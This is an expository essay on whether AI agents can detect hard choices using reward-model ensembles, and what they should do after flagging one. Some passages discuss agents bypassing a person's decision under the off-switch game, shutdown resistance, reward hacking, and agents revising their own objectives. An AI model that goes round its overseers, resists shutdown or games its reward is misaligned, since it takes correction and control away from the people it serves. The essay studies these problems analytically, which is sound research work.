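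Shared errors greatly weaken a unanimity rule. Suppose each of five members ranks 10 percent of easy pairs wrongly. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on about one pair in 100,000. If half of each member's errors come from a bias that all five share, they will all be wrong on about one pair in 20, and the ensemble will flag none of these pairs.

A shared bias can also hide a hard choice. One answer to a grieving person might be kinder and another more candid, and the person might be unable to say which is better. If every member of the ensemble scores longer answers higher and the kinder answer is longer, every member will rank it first. Training more members on the same data would reduce the errors that members make independently, but it would not remove the shared bias.

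### Later work on ensembles

Several later studies measured uncertainty differently. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to its scores for every answer to a question changes none of its predictions. Two members of an ensemble can therefore score an answer 5 points apart and still agree about every comparison. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, give this as a reason not to trust the variance of an ensemble's scores for single answers.

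*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, penalises ensemble members whose scores drift away from zero. Each method gives every answer an average score and an interval around that score. A prediction comparing two answers counts as confident only if their intervals do not overlap.

This overlap test can still flag easy choices. In the holiday example, the five members gave the Lisbon trip an average score of 6.00 and a slightly cheaper version of it 6.10. Intervals of one standard deviation on each side run from 5.68 to 6.32 for the original trip and from 5.77 to 6.43 for the cheaper one. These intervals overlap, so the test treats the prediction as unconfident, although all five members rank the cheaper trip higher. Wang's unanimity rule avoids this mistake because it compares the two scores within each member.

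*RewardUQ* covers four methods.

- Several small heads share one fixed network.
- Several members each make small adjustments to every layer of the network.
- One network scores an answer repeatedly with random parts switched off.
- One head uses a Bayesian formula to estimate how uncertain its weights are.

The researchers tuned the methods on about 62,000 comparisons and tested their accuracy and calibration on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer in each pair counts as correct. No method was best throughout. The model's size and starting point mattered most, and the methods with a fixed network did much better when that network had already been trained to score answers on about 26 million comparisons.

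At first sight, this result conflicts with Gleave and Irving's suspicion of shared starting points, since a better shared network improved the results. But *RewardUQ* ranks methods by a measure that rewards accuracy as well as well-placed confidence, so the improvement doesn't show that the members became more diverse. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and CT and CF of these are confident, the measure is

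CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

Suppose an ensemble gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right. Each confident correct prediction adds 1/840 to the measure, and each confident mistake subtracts 1/360. Confidence about a pair therefore raises the measure on average only if the prediction has more than a 70 percent chance of being right. Caution scores better than confidence on a hard choice whose label is effectively a coin toss. It helps equally on a tie, or on an unfamiliar pair where the model has to guess, so a high value doesn't show which of these the ensemble can detect.

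Calibration has the same weakness, because a model that predicts a 50 percent chance for a pair that splits people evenly is perfectly calibrated, whatever the reason for the split. In the two models examined closely, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 for predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for their upper and lower bounds.

Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement among their ten heads to make training more cautious. Their method penalises a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a larger penalty where the heads disagree more. They trained 80 copies of a small language model, GPT-2, with this varying penalty and 80 with a uniform one, then scored the results with a larger reward model. With the uniform penalty, 29 percent of the copies ended up worse than the original, compared with 5 percent with the varying penalty. The average scores of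 the two groups did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that disagreement can reduce the risk of a bad training run. But the judge was another reward model, so the experiment would not reveal errors the judge shared with the heads. It also included no human reports of difficulty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that lowers rewards when value estimates disagree and when simulated annotators disagree. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small simulated environments. It combines both kinds of disagreement into a single discount, which cannot show whether the agent lacked experience or the annotators disagreed. A flag for hard choices would need the same two measurements, reported separately.

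Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, return to the problem of what to ask people. They train one language model to write answers and another to write rival answers that make an ensemble's members disagree as much as possible. They measure disagreement by the variance in the members' predicted probabilities that one answer beats the other, so adding a constant to all of one member's scores doesn't change it. In small experiments with a synthetic stand-in for people, the trained language models found more comparisons on which the members disagreed and their average prediction was wrong.

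Formenti and colleagues count such an error only when the true preference is clearly on one side, because a reversed prediction on a near-tie may be mere noise. If everyone is torn over a pair and their forced choices split evenly, that pair can therefore never count as a success. They also describe the link between disagreement and error as heuristic, since ensemble members can agree on the wrong answer or disagree while their average is right.

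### Uncertainty from one model

Training and running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so developers often look for a signal of hard choices in a single model. The signal that takes the least compute is the gap between the scores of two answers. Flagging pairs with a small gap is the margin rule from the first section, which fails when a choice stays hard even after one option is clearly improved several times.

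Xu and colleagues instead measure how unfamiliar a pair of answers is. Their model takes both answers together as input and outputs a preference and an uncertainty score, which rises as the pair gets further from the training data. If the score is above a threshold, the program sends the pair to a slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict.

On RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another set of pairs with known correct answers, the model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty scores. These scores were also higher on the two benchmarks than on data like the model's training set. Sending uncertain pairs to the slower judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

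"Hard" means something different on these benchmarks. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the better answer differs subtly in content from the worse one, and its style may hide its quality. A leading reward model gets 46.6 percent of these pairs right, which is worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets 78.9 percent. A stronger judge can improve so much because the pairs have correct answers, which the choice facing Sartre's student does not.

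Xu and colleagues leave out the kind of uncertainty that more data cannot remove, because they expect a stronger judge to help little with it. Their formula even lowers the uncertainty for familiar pairs that people disagree about. A training comparison for which the model predicts probability p reduces the uncertainty of similar pairs in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90/10 split, so an evenly split comparison counts almost three times as much.

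With one feature and all constants set to 1, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 1.41 for a pair unlike anything in the data. After 400 evenly split comparisons of the same pair, the uncertainty falls to about 1.005, close to the minimum of 1. The formula would therefore rate a hard choice that appears often in the data as one of the safest to leave to the model, while an easy choice on an unfamiliar topic would go to the judge.

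The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ*, which ranked highest in most settings, computes uncertainty from which pairs are in the training data, not from which answer people chose. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in any number of comparisons would leave the uncertainty unchanged. The method can therefore work well for finding gaps in the data, but it cannot detect that people were torn.

### Pairs that divide annotators

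The closest tests of the flag compare a model's output with disagreement among people. *Diverging Preferences* (Michael Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. Most of the disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style, which contradicts the common assumption that disagreement is noise. Ordinary reward models often scored one answer clearly higher even when the annotators were divided, and language models acting as judges also tended to pick a clear winner. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer were better at identifying the divisive pairs.

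A handful of votes gives only a rough measure of how divided annotators are. If each annotator has an 80 percent chance of choosing the first answer, four annotators will disagree on 59 percent of such pairs. If each has a 50 percent chance, four will be unanimous on one pair in eight. Some of a model's apparent mistakes in a test of this kind would therefore be due to which annotators happened to vote.

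Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) had developed a similar approach in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. One of their tests used a dataset in which some comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model blends the two standards into one score. Their model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range can be a sign that the standards conflict. Judging answers by the low end of the range instead of the average made the model less likely to favour answers that complied with harmful requests.

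This test comes closer to Wang's case than most others, because the researchers knew which two objectives were in conflict. But each comparison applied only one of the objectives, so the data show that the two can favour different answers, not that anyone who held both would be unable to choose.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer cannot learn both the average and the spread from comparisons alone. Suppose two answers have average scores 0.36 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model then predicts that people will choose the better one 60 percent of the time. It makes the same prediction if the averages are 3.6 apart and the standard deviations are 10.

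Their solution adds two labels to each answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84 percent chance of passing the low one and a 16 percent chance of passing the high one, its average quality must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 percent, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Comparisons alone might not have shown that the second answer is more divisive.

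Fang and colleagues trained the model to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer instead of only the majority's choice. In simulations, it recovered averages and spreads. It also outperformed rival reward models on four real datasets with divided votes, and language models trained with it gave better answers. But existing datasets rarely include quality labels for single answers, so the researchers derived the threshold labels from other reward models or from ratings, including those of language-model judges. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on those models and ratings.

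A separate spread for each answer also cannot represent the small improvement test properly, because the formula treats the scores of two answers as independent. If we give Lisbon and the slightly cheaper Lisbon the averages and spreads of the five members in the holiday example, the formula predicts that people will choose the cheaper trip only 59 percent of the time. Yet all five members prefer the cheaper trip, because those who score one version highly also score the other highly. A model with separate spreads discards this correlation, which an ensemble keeps, and so makes an obvious improvement look divisive.

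Even a model that predicted annotators' votes perfectly would not show that a choice was hard, because when each person makes a single forced choice, a split vote can mean either that they firmly disagree or that they are all undecided.

### Asking a language model

A developer can also ask a language model directly how contentious a choice is. Banerjee and colleagues asked three models to represent a diverse population and give a range between 1 and 100 for the aesthetic value of a text, with a wider range if people would disagree. They then used the width of the range to make training more cautious. The share of runs that ended worse than the original model fell from 36 to 7 percent in one experiment, but only from 48 to 41 percent in another.

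These results provide little evidence about whether the ranges were accurate. The researchers drew each training reward at random from the range and treated the midpoint of the same range as the true reward, so they tested whether cautious training works under noise of a known size. To test the language models' judgement, they would have had to compare the ranges with ratings from real people.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2025) have a language model compare two answers under one written principle at a time. The model can also judge that a principle favours neither answer, so the principles may agree, conflict or all favour neither. These principles are closer to Wang's ensemble than ten heads on a shared network are, because a developer can read each one and decide whether a reasonable person could hold it. The method also distinguishes conflict from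 indifference, which is impossible when the model must pick one of the answers.

But one language model applies all the principles, so a bias in that model can affect every verdict. The choice of principles also matters, because a trivial one can create a conflict, just as an extreme weight on cake can. Hosseini and colleagues found that leading models often failed to recognise when stated preferences left a question unsettled, which is another reason to check such judgements against people's own reports.

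Letting a model label two answers a tie does not solve the problem either. The judge in Xu and colleagues' routing experiments can do this, but the label is as ambiguous as a single button for people who can't choose.

### A test with four kinds of pairs

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published test, labels pairs as hard, tied, easy or unfamiliar and counts the false and missed flags for each kind. Some of the pairs would be simple to prepare. Easy pairs could come from comparisons on which people agree and give the same answer when asked again. Ties could come from two wordings of the same answer, and unfamiliar pairs from a topic on which experts agree but which the researchers left out of the training data. Hard pairs would need people who repeatedly report that they cannot choose and whose answers pass the small improvement test.

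Without such a test, an ensemble can look successful for the wrong reason. The table gives invented figures for an ensemble that flags most hard choices but also reacts strongly to ties and unfamiliar topics. The last column shows the share of pairs on which the ensemble's preferred answer differs from the recorded human choice. For hard choices and ties, the human is equally likely to choose either answer.

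| Kind of pair | Number out of 1,000 | Share flagged | Flags | Share "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 80% | 40 | 50% |
| Tied | 100 | 60% | 60 | 50% |
| Unfamiliar | 150 | 60% | 90 | 30% |
| Easy | 700 | 5% | 35 | 5% |

Only 40 of the 225 flags, or 18 percent, mark hard choices. An experimenter who checked only accuracy would miss this and conclude that the flags work well. If flags and errors are independent within each kind, the ensemble is "wrong" on about 35 percent of the pairs it flags and 10 percent of those it does not.

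## Models of what the agent should do after it raises a flag

Even if an ensemble flagged every hard choice correctly, the agent would still have to decide what to do next. In the holiday example, it must book Lisbon, book Barcelona or ask someone. Many agents also make a series of related choices, and a response that is harmless in one choice can do harm over several.

### The money pump

Suppose the holiday program holds the slightly cheaper Lisbon trip, which scores (8.2, 4). A travel site offers to swap it for Barcelona. The ensemble's members disagree about which trip is better, so the program has no preference and may accept. The site then offers to swap Barcelona for Lisbon at the original, slightly higher price, which scores (8, 4). The members disagree again, so the program may accept this swap too. It now holds a trip that every member ranks below the one it started with.

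This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent's preferences allow but that leaves it worse off. The site could then restore the discount for a small fee, which every member would agree to pay, and start again. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each flag has a one in four chance of accepting both swaps. Over ten such bookings, it has a 94 percent chance of losing at least one discount.

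An agent with complete preferences would not make both swaps. If it were indifferent between the cheaper Lisbon trip and Barcelona, it would prefer Barcelona to the original Lisbon trip and refuse the second swap. In his 2022 book on money pumps, Johan Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to conclude that incomplete preferences are irrational. Elliott Thornley disagrees, pointing out that the agent's preferences don't require it to make the swaps and that a simple rule prevents the loss.

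Under Thornley's rule, the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The program may still give up the cheaper Lisbon trip for Barcelona, but it must then refuse the original Lisbon trip. The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, because the program doesn't prefer Lisbon to Barcelona. Sami Petersen formalised a rule of this kind in 2023 and proved that no other series of actions would predictably have made the agent better off by its own preferences, however large or complicated the tree of possible choices.

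Gustafsson objects to rules that depend on the past because, in his view, what is rational now depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Two programs that both hold Barcelona and receive the same offer should therefore have the same permissible choices, even if one once held the cheaper Lisbon trip. A defender can answer that the past only settles what the agent's preferences leave open. An engineer can easily implement the rule with a log of rejected options. But if separate copies of the program handle the two swaps and don't share the log, neither copy will detect the loss.

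Thornley also wants incomplete preferences for a practical purpose, to make agents that neither resist being shut down nor try to cause it. Indifference would not be enough, because a slight improvement to either outcome would make the agent prefer that outcome. If the outcomes are incommensurable, the agent can still lack a preference after such an improvement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes instead that obeying a shutdown instruction take absolute priority over the agent's task. No set of expected scores can represent such a priority, so a designer would have to add it separately from the ensemble.

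### A committee whose members can veto

Another way to avoid the pump is to keep the current option unless every member agrees to change it. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of this kind. One of its examples is an agent with no preference between pepperoni and mushroom pizza. Each member scores the options by their position in an order that places every option after those the agent likes less. Incomplete preferences allow more than one such order.

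Every member must rank the cheaper Lisbon trip above the original one, but Barcelona can go anywhere in the ranking. One member could rank Barcelona last and another could rank it first. Both would approve a discount on Lisbon, but a swap between Lisbon and Barcelona in either direction would get a veto from one of them. The program therefore keeps whichever city it already has and never loses the discount.

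The committee's decisions depend on the default it starts from, so whoever sets the default can settle a hard choice. A traveller with nothing booked has no default. If "no holiday" counts as the default, both cities may be better than it, and the committee still can't choose between them.

Vetoes can also block useful changes. Suppose the program holds Barcelona for the summer and Porto for the winter, and could swap Barcelona for Lisbon and Porto for Florence. Porto scores (9, 3) and Florence (5, 8). The table shows how much each swap would gain or lose for the two members with the most extreme weights.

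| Swap | Member with 0.60 on price | Member with 0.40 on price |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona for Lisbon | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Porto for Florence | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Both | +0.2 | +0.3 |

One member vetoes each swap, but both members would gain from making the two swaps together. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that a committee's members have a reason to agree to such deals in advance. If they keep doing so, the committee comes to act as if its preferences were complete. In this example, a single scorer with a weight of 0.54 on price would also make both swaps.

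If the committee had made the deal, the agent would swap Barcelona for Lisbon without raising a flag, even though the choice between the cities would be as hard as before.

There are two replies. First, incomplete preferences need not come from members who bargain. Reward models in an ensemble only score options, so they will not bargain unless an engineer builds a way for them to. Second, the agent can get the same gain by applying the unanimity rule to whole plans instead of single swaps. Every member prefers Lisbon and Florence to Barcelona and Porto, so the agent rules out keeping both bookings.

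Three plans remain, and the members disagree about which is best. Barcelona and Florence is best at weights below about 0.53, Lisbon and Florence between 0.53 and 0.56, and Lisbon and Porto above 0.56. Even E-admissibility would keep all three. The agent could show the traveller these plans and flag the choice once, which would be more useful than two separate flags. Once she picks a plan, the bookings will look as if they came from a single weight, but she will have chosen the plan herself. The agent can offer whole plans only if it knows early enough which choices are coming.

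### Acting, deferring or doing nothing

An agent can also defer to a person. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a simple game to study when an agent would do this. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon extend the game to an agent that learns what a person wants from her past choices. The agent has found a new option and can compare it with the current one. It can take the new option, do nothing, or defer. If it defers, the person either allows the new option or switches the agent off and keeps the current one. The agent's only goal is to get the person the option with the higher utility for her.

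In the basic version, the person has a single utility function. A rational person always chooses the option with higher utility, while an error-prone person compares utilities with random noise added. The agent may be uncertain about the person's utilities or treat its estimate of them as exact. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove four results.

| | Rational person | Error-prone person |
|---|---|---|
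| **Uncertain agent** | Deferring is always best | Depends on the amounts of uncertainty and error |
| **Certain agent** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |

A rational person takes the new option exactly when it is better, so deferring to her always gives the better of the two options. An agent that already knew which was better could do equally well by choosing alone. If the person makes mistakes, an agent that is certain which option is better expects to do worse by asking her, because she might overrule a correct decision.

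Their formula shows how the uncertain agent balances its own ignorance against the person's mistakes. Suppose it expects the new option to be better by m, with a standard deviation of q, and the person's noise on each option has a standard deviation of σ. If s is the square root of q² + 2σ², the gain from deferring instead of acting, for positive m, is

(q²/s) φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The first term is what the agent gains from the person's knowledge. The second is a penalty for turning down an option that looks better on average. The table sets m to 1.

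| Agent's uncertainty, q | Person's noise, σ | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.26 |

With the same error-prone person, the agent acts alone when q is 1 and defers when q is 2. An overconfident agent therefore defers too little. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon confirmed this in 1,000 simulations of agents learning from 30 noisy preferences. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never found it best to defer. Agents that used any of three methods to represent their uncertainty sometimes did, and the choice of method made little difference.

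Asking also takes the person's time. If the agent counts this as a penalty, however small, it never defers when it is certain, even to a rational person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not penalise the agent for communicating with her. Without a penalty, however, the agent would send her every question with even a tiny expected benefit.

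The game also assumes that the agent and the person have compatible beliefs about the world. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon acknowledge work by Garber and colleagues showing that the guarantees can fail without this assumption. If the agent knows that a hotel has closed and the traveller doesn't, the agent can't learn anything about her values from her decision to keep the booking.

### Why a torn person looks irrational

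So far, the person has had only one utility function, so none of her choices has been hard. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon next give her two, which she has to combine whenever someone forces her to choose. They assume that she draws a slightly different weight each time. Her weights span a range, like those that Ana, the traveller, accepts on price, but weights near the middle are more likely than the others.

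Let t be the person's average weight on the first utility and τ measure how much the weight varies. If the new option is better by d₁ on the first utility and by d₂ on the second, she chooses it with a probability of approximately

Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)).

The numerator is the advantage at her average weight. The denominator acts like the size of her errors, and it is largest when the two utilities rank the options in opposite orders by wide margins.

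In the holiday example, let the two utilities be price and architecture, with t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. At the average weight, Barcelona scores 0.25 higher than Lisbon, but the traveller still chooses Lisbon about 38 percent of the time. The hotels at (6.5, 6) and (6, 6) also differ by 0.25 at that weight, but she almost never chooses the lower-scoring one because price and architecture do not conflict.

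An agent that assumes a single utility function will treat her choices of Lisbon as mistakes. If it is also certain of her average weight, it expects to lose about 0.1 by deferring to her on the cities and almost nothing by deferring on the hotels, so it has the strongest reason to bypass her on the choice she finds hard. This is a serious problem for systems trained on forced choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call the usual way of collecting such data flawed from the start.

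Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon propose to let the person report that she cannot compare the options, and to let the agent keep a separate score for each utility. One plan then counts as better than another only if the first dominates the second. With these changes, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the agent is uncertain. They consider this to essentially recover their earlier results.

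But deferring can be undominated without being the best option. Suppose the current booking is Barcelona and the new option is Lisbon. The person in the model keeps her booking unless the new option is better, so deferring and doing nothing both lead to Barcelona. Acting leads to Lisbon, which is incommensurable with Barcelona. The agent therefore has no preference among acting, deferring and doing nothing. The result removes the agent's reason to bypass the person, but a reason to ask her has to come from a view about who should make hard choices.

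### Handing the choice to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for people, and rejects limiting them to giving information. But she writes that in hard choices a machine should "halt its processing and await human input", a line that Wang quotes.

Chang's proposal applies to a narrower set of choices than many people would call hard. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she counts a choice as hard only when the options are on a par, such as becoming a commercial lawyer or a philosopher. An ensemble that flagged every disagreement would stop for many choices that her argument does not cover.

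Chang thinks that a person facing a hard choice can commit to an option, which a machine can't do for her. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* explains this with a choice between three possible partners, Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par. By committing to Harry, you make him the best partner for you. If you instead "drift" into the relationship, you choose Harry intentionally but don't commit to him, and he remains on a par with the others. A machine might predict which partner you would commit to, but Chang argues that its values and yours will diverge unless you actually commit.

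An agent that asks for help must therefore record what kind of answer it gets. Suppose the traveller chooses Barcelona and the program takes this as a commitment to architecture. It drops every weight on price above 0.53, because Lisbon would win at those weights. All the remaining members rank Florence above Porto, so the program books Florence next time without asking. This is correct if the traveller did commit to architecture, but if she only drifted, the program has missed a hard choice. It could avoid this mistake by asking whether her answer should also apply to future trips.

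Wang doubts that a machine must identify hard choices merely because people face them, since we have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions for us without requiring this. Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, whereas no current AI agent responds to reasons. These objections count against deriving a duty to ask from Chang's theory alone, but they don't apply to the simpler argument that some choices belong to the person whose life they affect. A traveller can reasonably want to decide where she goes on holiday even if commitments don't create value.

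### Picking at random

A random pick is fast and uses few resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. Wang thinks picking arbitrarily is entirely appropriate when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though it often seems unfitting for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. Chang disagrees about the cities, but her objection to coin tosses concerns only how the options relate to each other. It does not cover extrinsic reasons, such as saving time, so she does not rule out an arbitrary pick by a car that has no time to ask.

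Tossing a separate coin for each choice can still leave the program with a combination that every member likes less than another. In the example with two trips, a program that tossed a coin for each swap would end up with Barcelona and Porto a quarter of the time, even though every member prefers Lisbon and Florence. A better method is to draw one weight at random from the range at the start and use it for every choice. The program would then never keep Barcelona and Porto, and it couldn't fall into the money pump, because a single weight ranks all the options. If it drew the weight evenly from 0.40 to 0.60, it would book Barcelona and Florence about 65 percent of the time, Lisbon and Florence 13 percent, and Lisbon and Porto 22 percent.

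After the draw, this program acts exactly like one with a single score, but it can still use the full range to detect hard choices and tell the traveller which bookings depended on the draw. She could then change them. If the bookings are refundable, this takes less of her time than being asked before every booking.

Wang also raises the question of responsibility. Randomising partly releases an agent from accountability because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal state and its choice. The agent's designers are still responsible for using a random draw where one was inappropriate. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let us accept some of these gaps. A doctor might be relieved not to have chosen which of two similar patients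 received a kidney. But a patient's family might still want a person to answer for the decision, and the doctor's relief would not determine what the family is owed.

### Letting the agent revise its objectives

People sometimes settle a hard choice by deliberating instead of asking someone or tossing a coin. Sartre's student might think about what matters to him, come to care more about the war than before, and then prefer to leave. Wang calls this resolving a choice, or going from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. The Resolution Problem is Wang's claim that AI agents could not do this even if they could identify hard choices.

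Wang's main reason is that no known technology lets an agent change its objectives the way people change their desires. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but they follow learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang treats the lack of comparable autonomy as a fact about current systems and does not try to prove that it is permanent.

It is unclear what an agent must do to count as resolving a choice. Suppose the holiday program reasoned about the traveller's past trips and then narrowed its range of weights from 0.40–0.60 to 0.40–0.50. It would now prefer Barcelona. Wang would not count this if the program had only followed a rule for dropping members, because making an agent form a preference is trivial. The change must come from a process in which the agent itself evolves. But Wang gives no test to distinguish such a process from a complicated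 rule. A person's deliberation also depends on a brain and an upbringing that she did not choose. Wang replies that people, though constrained by their environment, do not usually revise their aims to serve a higher authority's purposes.

Wang also gives reasons not to build such agents even if we could. An agent that changes its objectives might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. Resolving a hard choice requires only limited freedom, but the line between limited and full freedom may be hard to draw. We may want people to make some trade-offs between values themselves. An agent's decisions would also be harder to explain if its objectives kept changing.

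In the holiday program, an engineer could limit the risk by keeping every weight between 0.40 and 0.60, so that each choice remained one a reasonable traveller could make. However, if the program narrowed the range after each hard choice and never widened it, it would eventually have almost a single weight and stop flagging anything. The agent would then be back to using one score, with a weight it had picked itself.

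The case for self-revision is strongest where neither a person nor a random pick is suitable. Wang also argues that if we should hold some AI agents accountable for hard choices, which Wang admits is "a big 'if'", those agents must be able to resolve the choices instead of picking at random. Wang reaches no verdict and recommends weighing the possible gains against the risks. The gains are hard to estimate until someone can say what successful resolution would look like, but the risk of losing flags is already clear.

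### When asking pays

Flagging hard choices for a human to decide can also defeat the purpose of the agent. If a self-driving car chose a path ten times a second and only one choice in a thousand were hard, its driver would have to step in 36 times an hour. Wang warns that handing over every hard choice could cause severe safety hazards, and thinks similar problems probably affect automated trading, healthcare and military systems.

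People can sometimes make the hard choice in advance. In Wang's example of donated livers, each allocation policy automatically ranks patients once its settings are fixed. The hard choice is between policies, and people can take months over it. A car's designers could likewise ask the public or a regulator to choose between sets of weights before the car goes on sale. This deals only with conflicts that the designers foresee, but it adds no delay while the car is driving.

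When the agent does have time to ask, three amounts decide whether asking is worthwhile. Let c be the cost of a question and L the cost of settling a hard choice without the person. In a hard choice neither option is worse, so L measures the harm of taking the decision away from her, or of leaving something serious to chance. Let M be the cost of a wrong pick when one option really is better. If a share h of the flags mark hard choices, and on a share e the agent would otherwise pick the worse option, asking about flagged choices pays when

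hL + eM > c.

The invented figures from the end of the previous section show how this works. The ensemble flagged 225 of 1,000 choices, of which 40 were hard choices and 60 were ties. The other 125 were unfamiliar or easy, and the agent would have picked the worse option in about 29 of them. Suppose that each question carries a penalty of 1, that L and M are both 4, and that the person always answers correctly.

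| Policy | Cost of questions | Benefit from hard choices | Benefit from avoided mistakes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask when flagged | 225 | 160 | 115 | +50 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 200 | 320 | −480 |

Asking about flagged choices is worthwhile only because it also avoids mistakes. The hard choices alone bring a benefit of 160 at a cost of 225. A company could therefore find that asking was worthwhile and wrongly conclude that the ensemble was good at detecting hard choices.

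If the engineer used the small improvement test to remove the 60 ties without losing any other flags, the net benefit would rise from 50 to 110. But if the person answered 20 percent of the unfamiliar and easy questions wrongly, the benefit from avoided mistakes would fall from 115 to 15, and asking would produce a net loss of 50. The agent in the assistance game stops deferring to an error-prone person for the same reason. Frequent false flags could cause such errors, because a person who has to answer too many questions may stop reading them carefully.

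The stakes matter even more. If c is 10, because the driver has to take control of a moving car, asking about the same 225 flags loses 1,975. If L is 100 instead, as it might be for a choice between careers, asking is worthwhile even when only a little more than 1 percent of the flags mark hard choices. If L is zero, as Wang's view of Lisbon and Barcelona suggests, asking the traveller about a hard choice only wastes her time. The same ensemble could therefore be good enough for career advice and useless in a car, so its designers need to set c, L and M for each use before they decide how many false flags they can accept.
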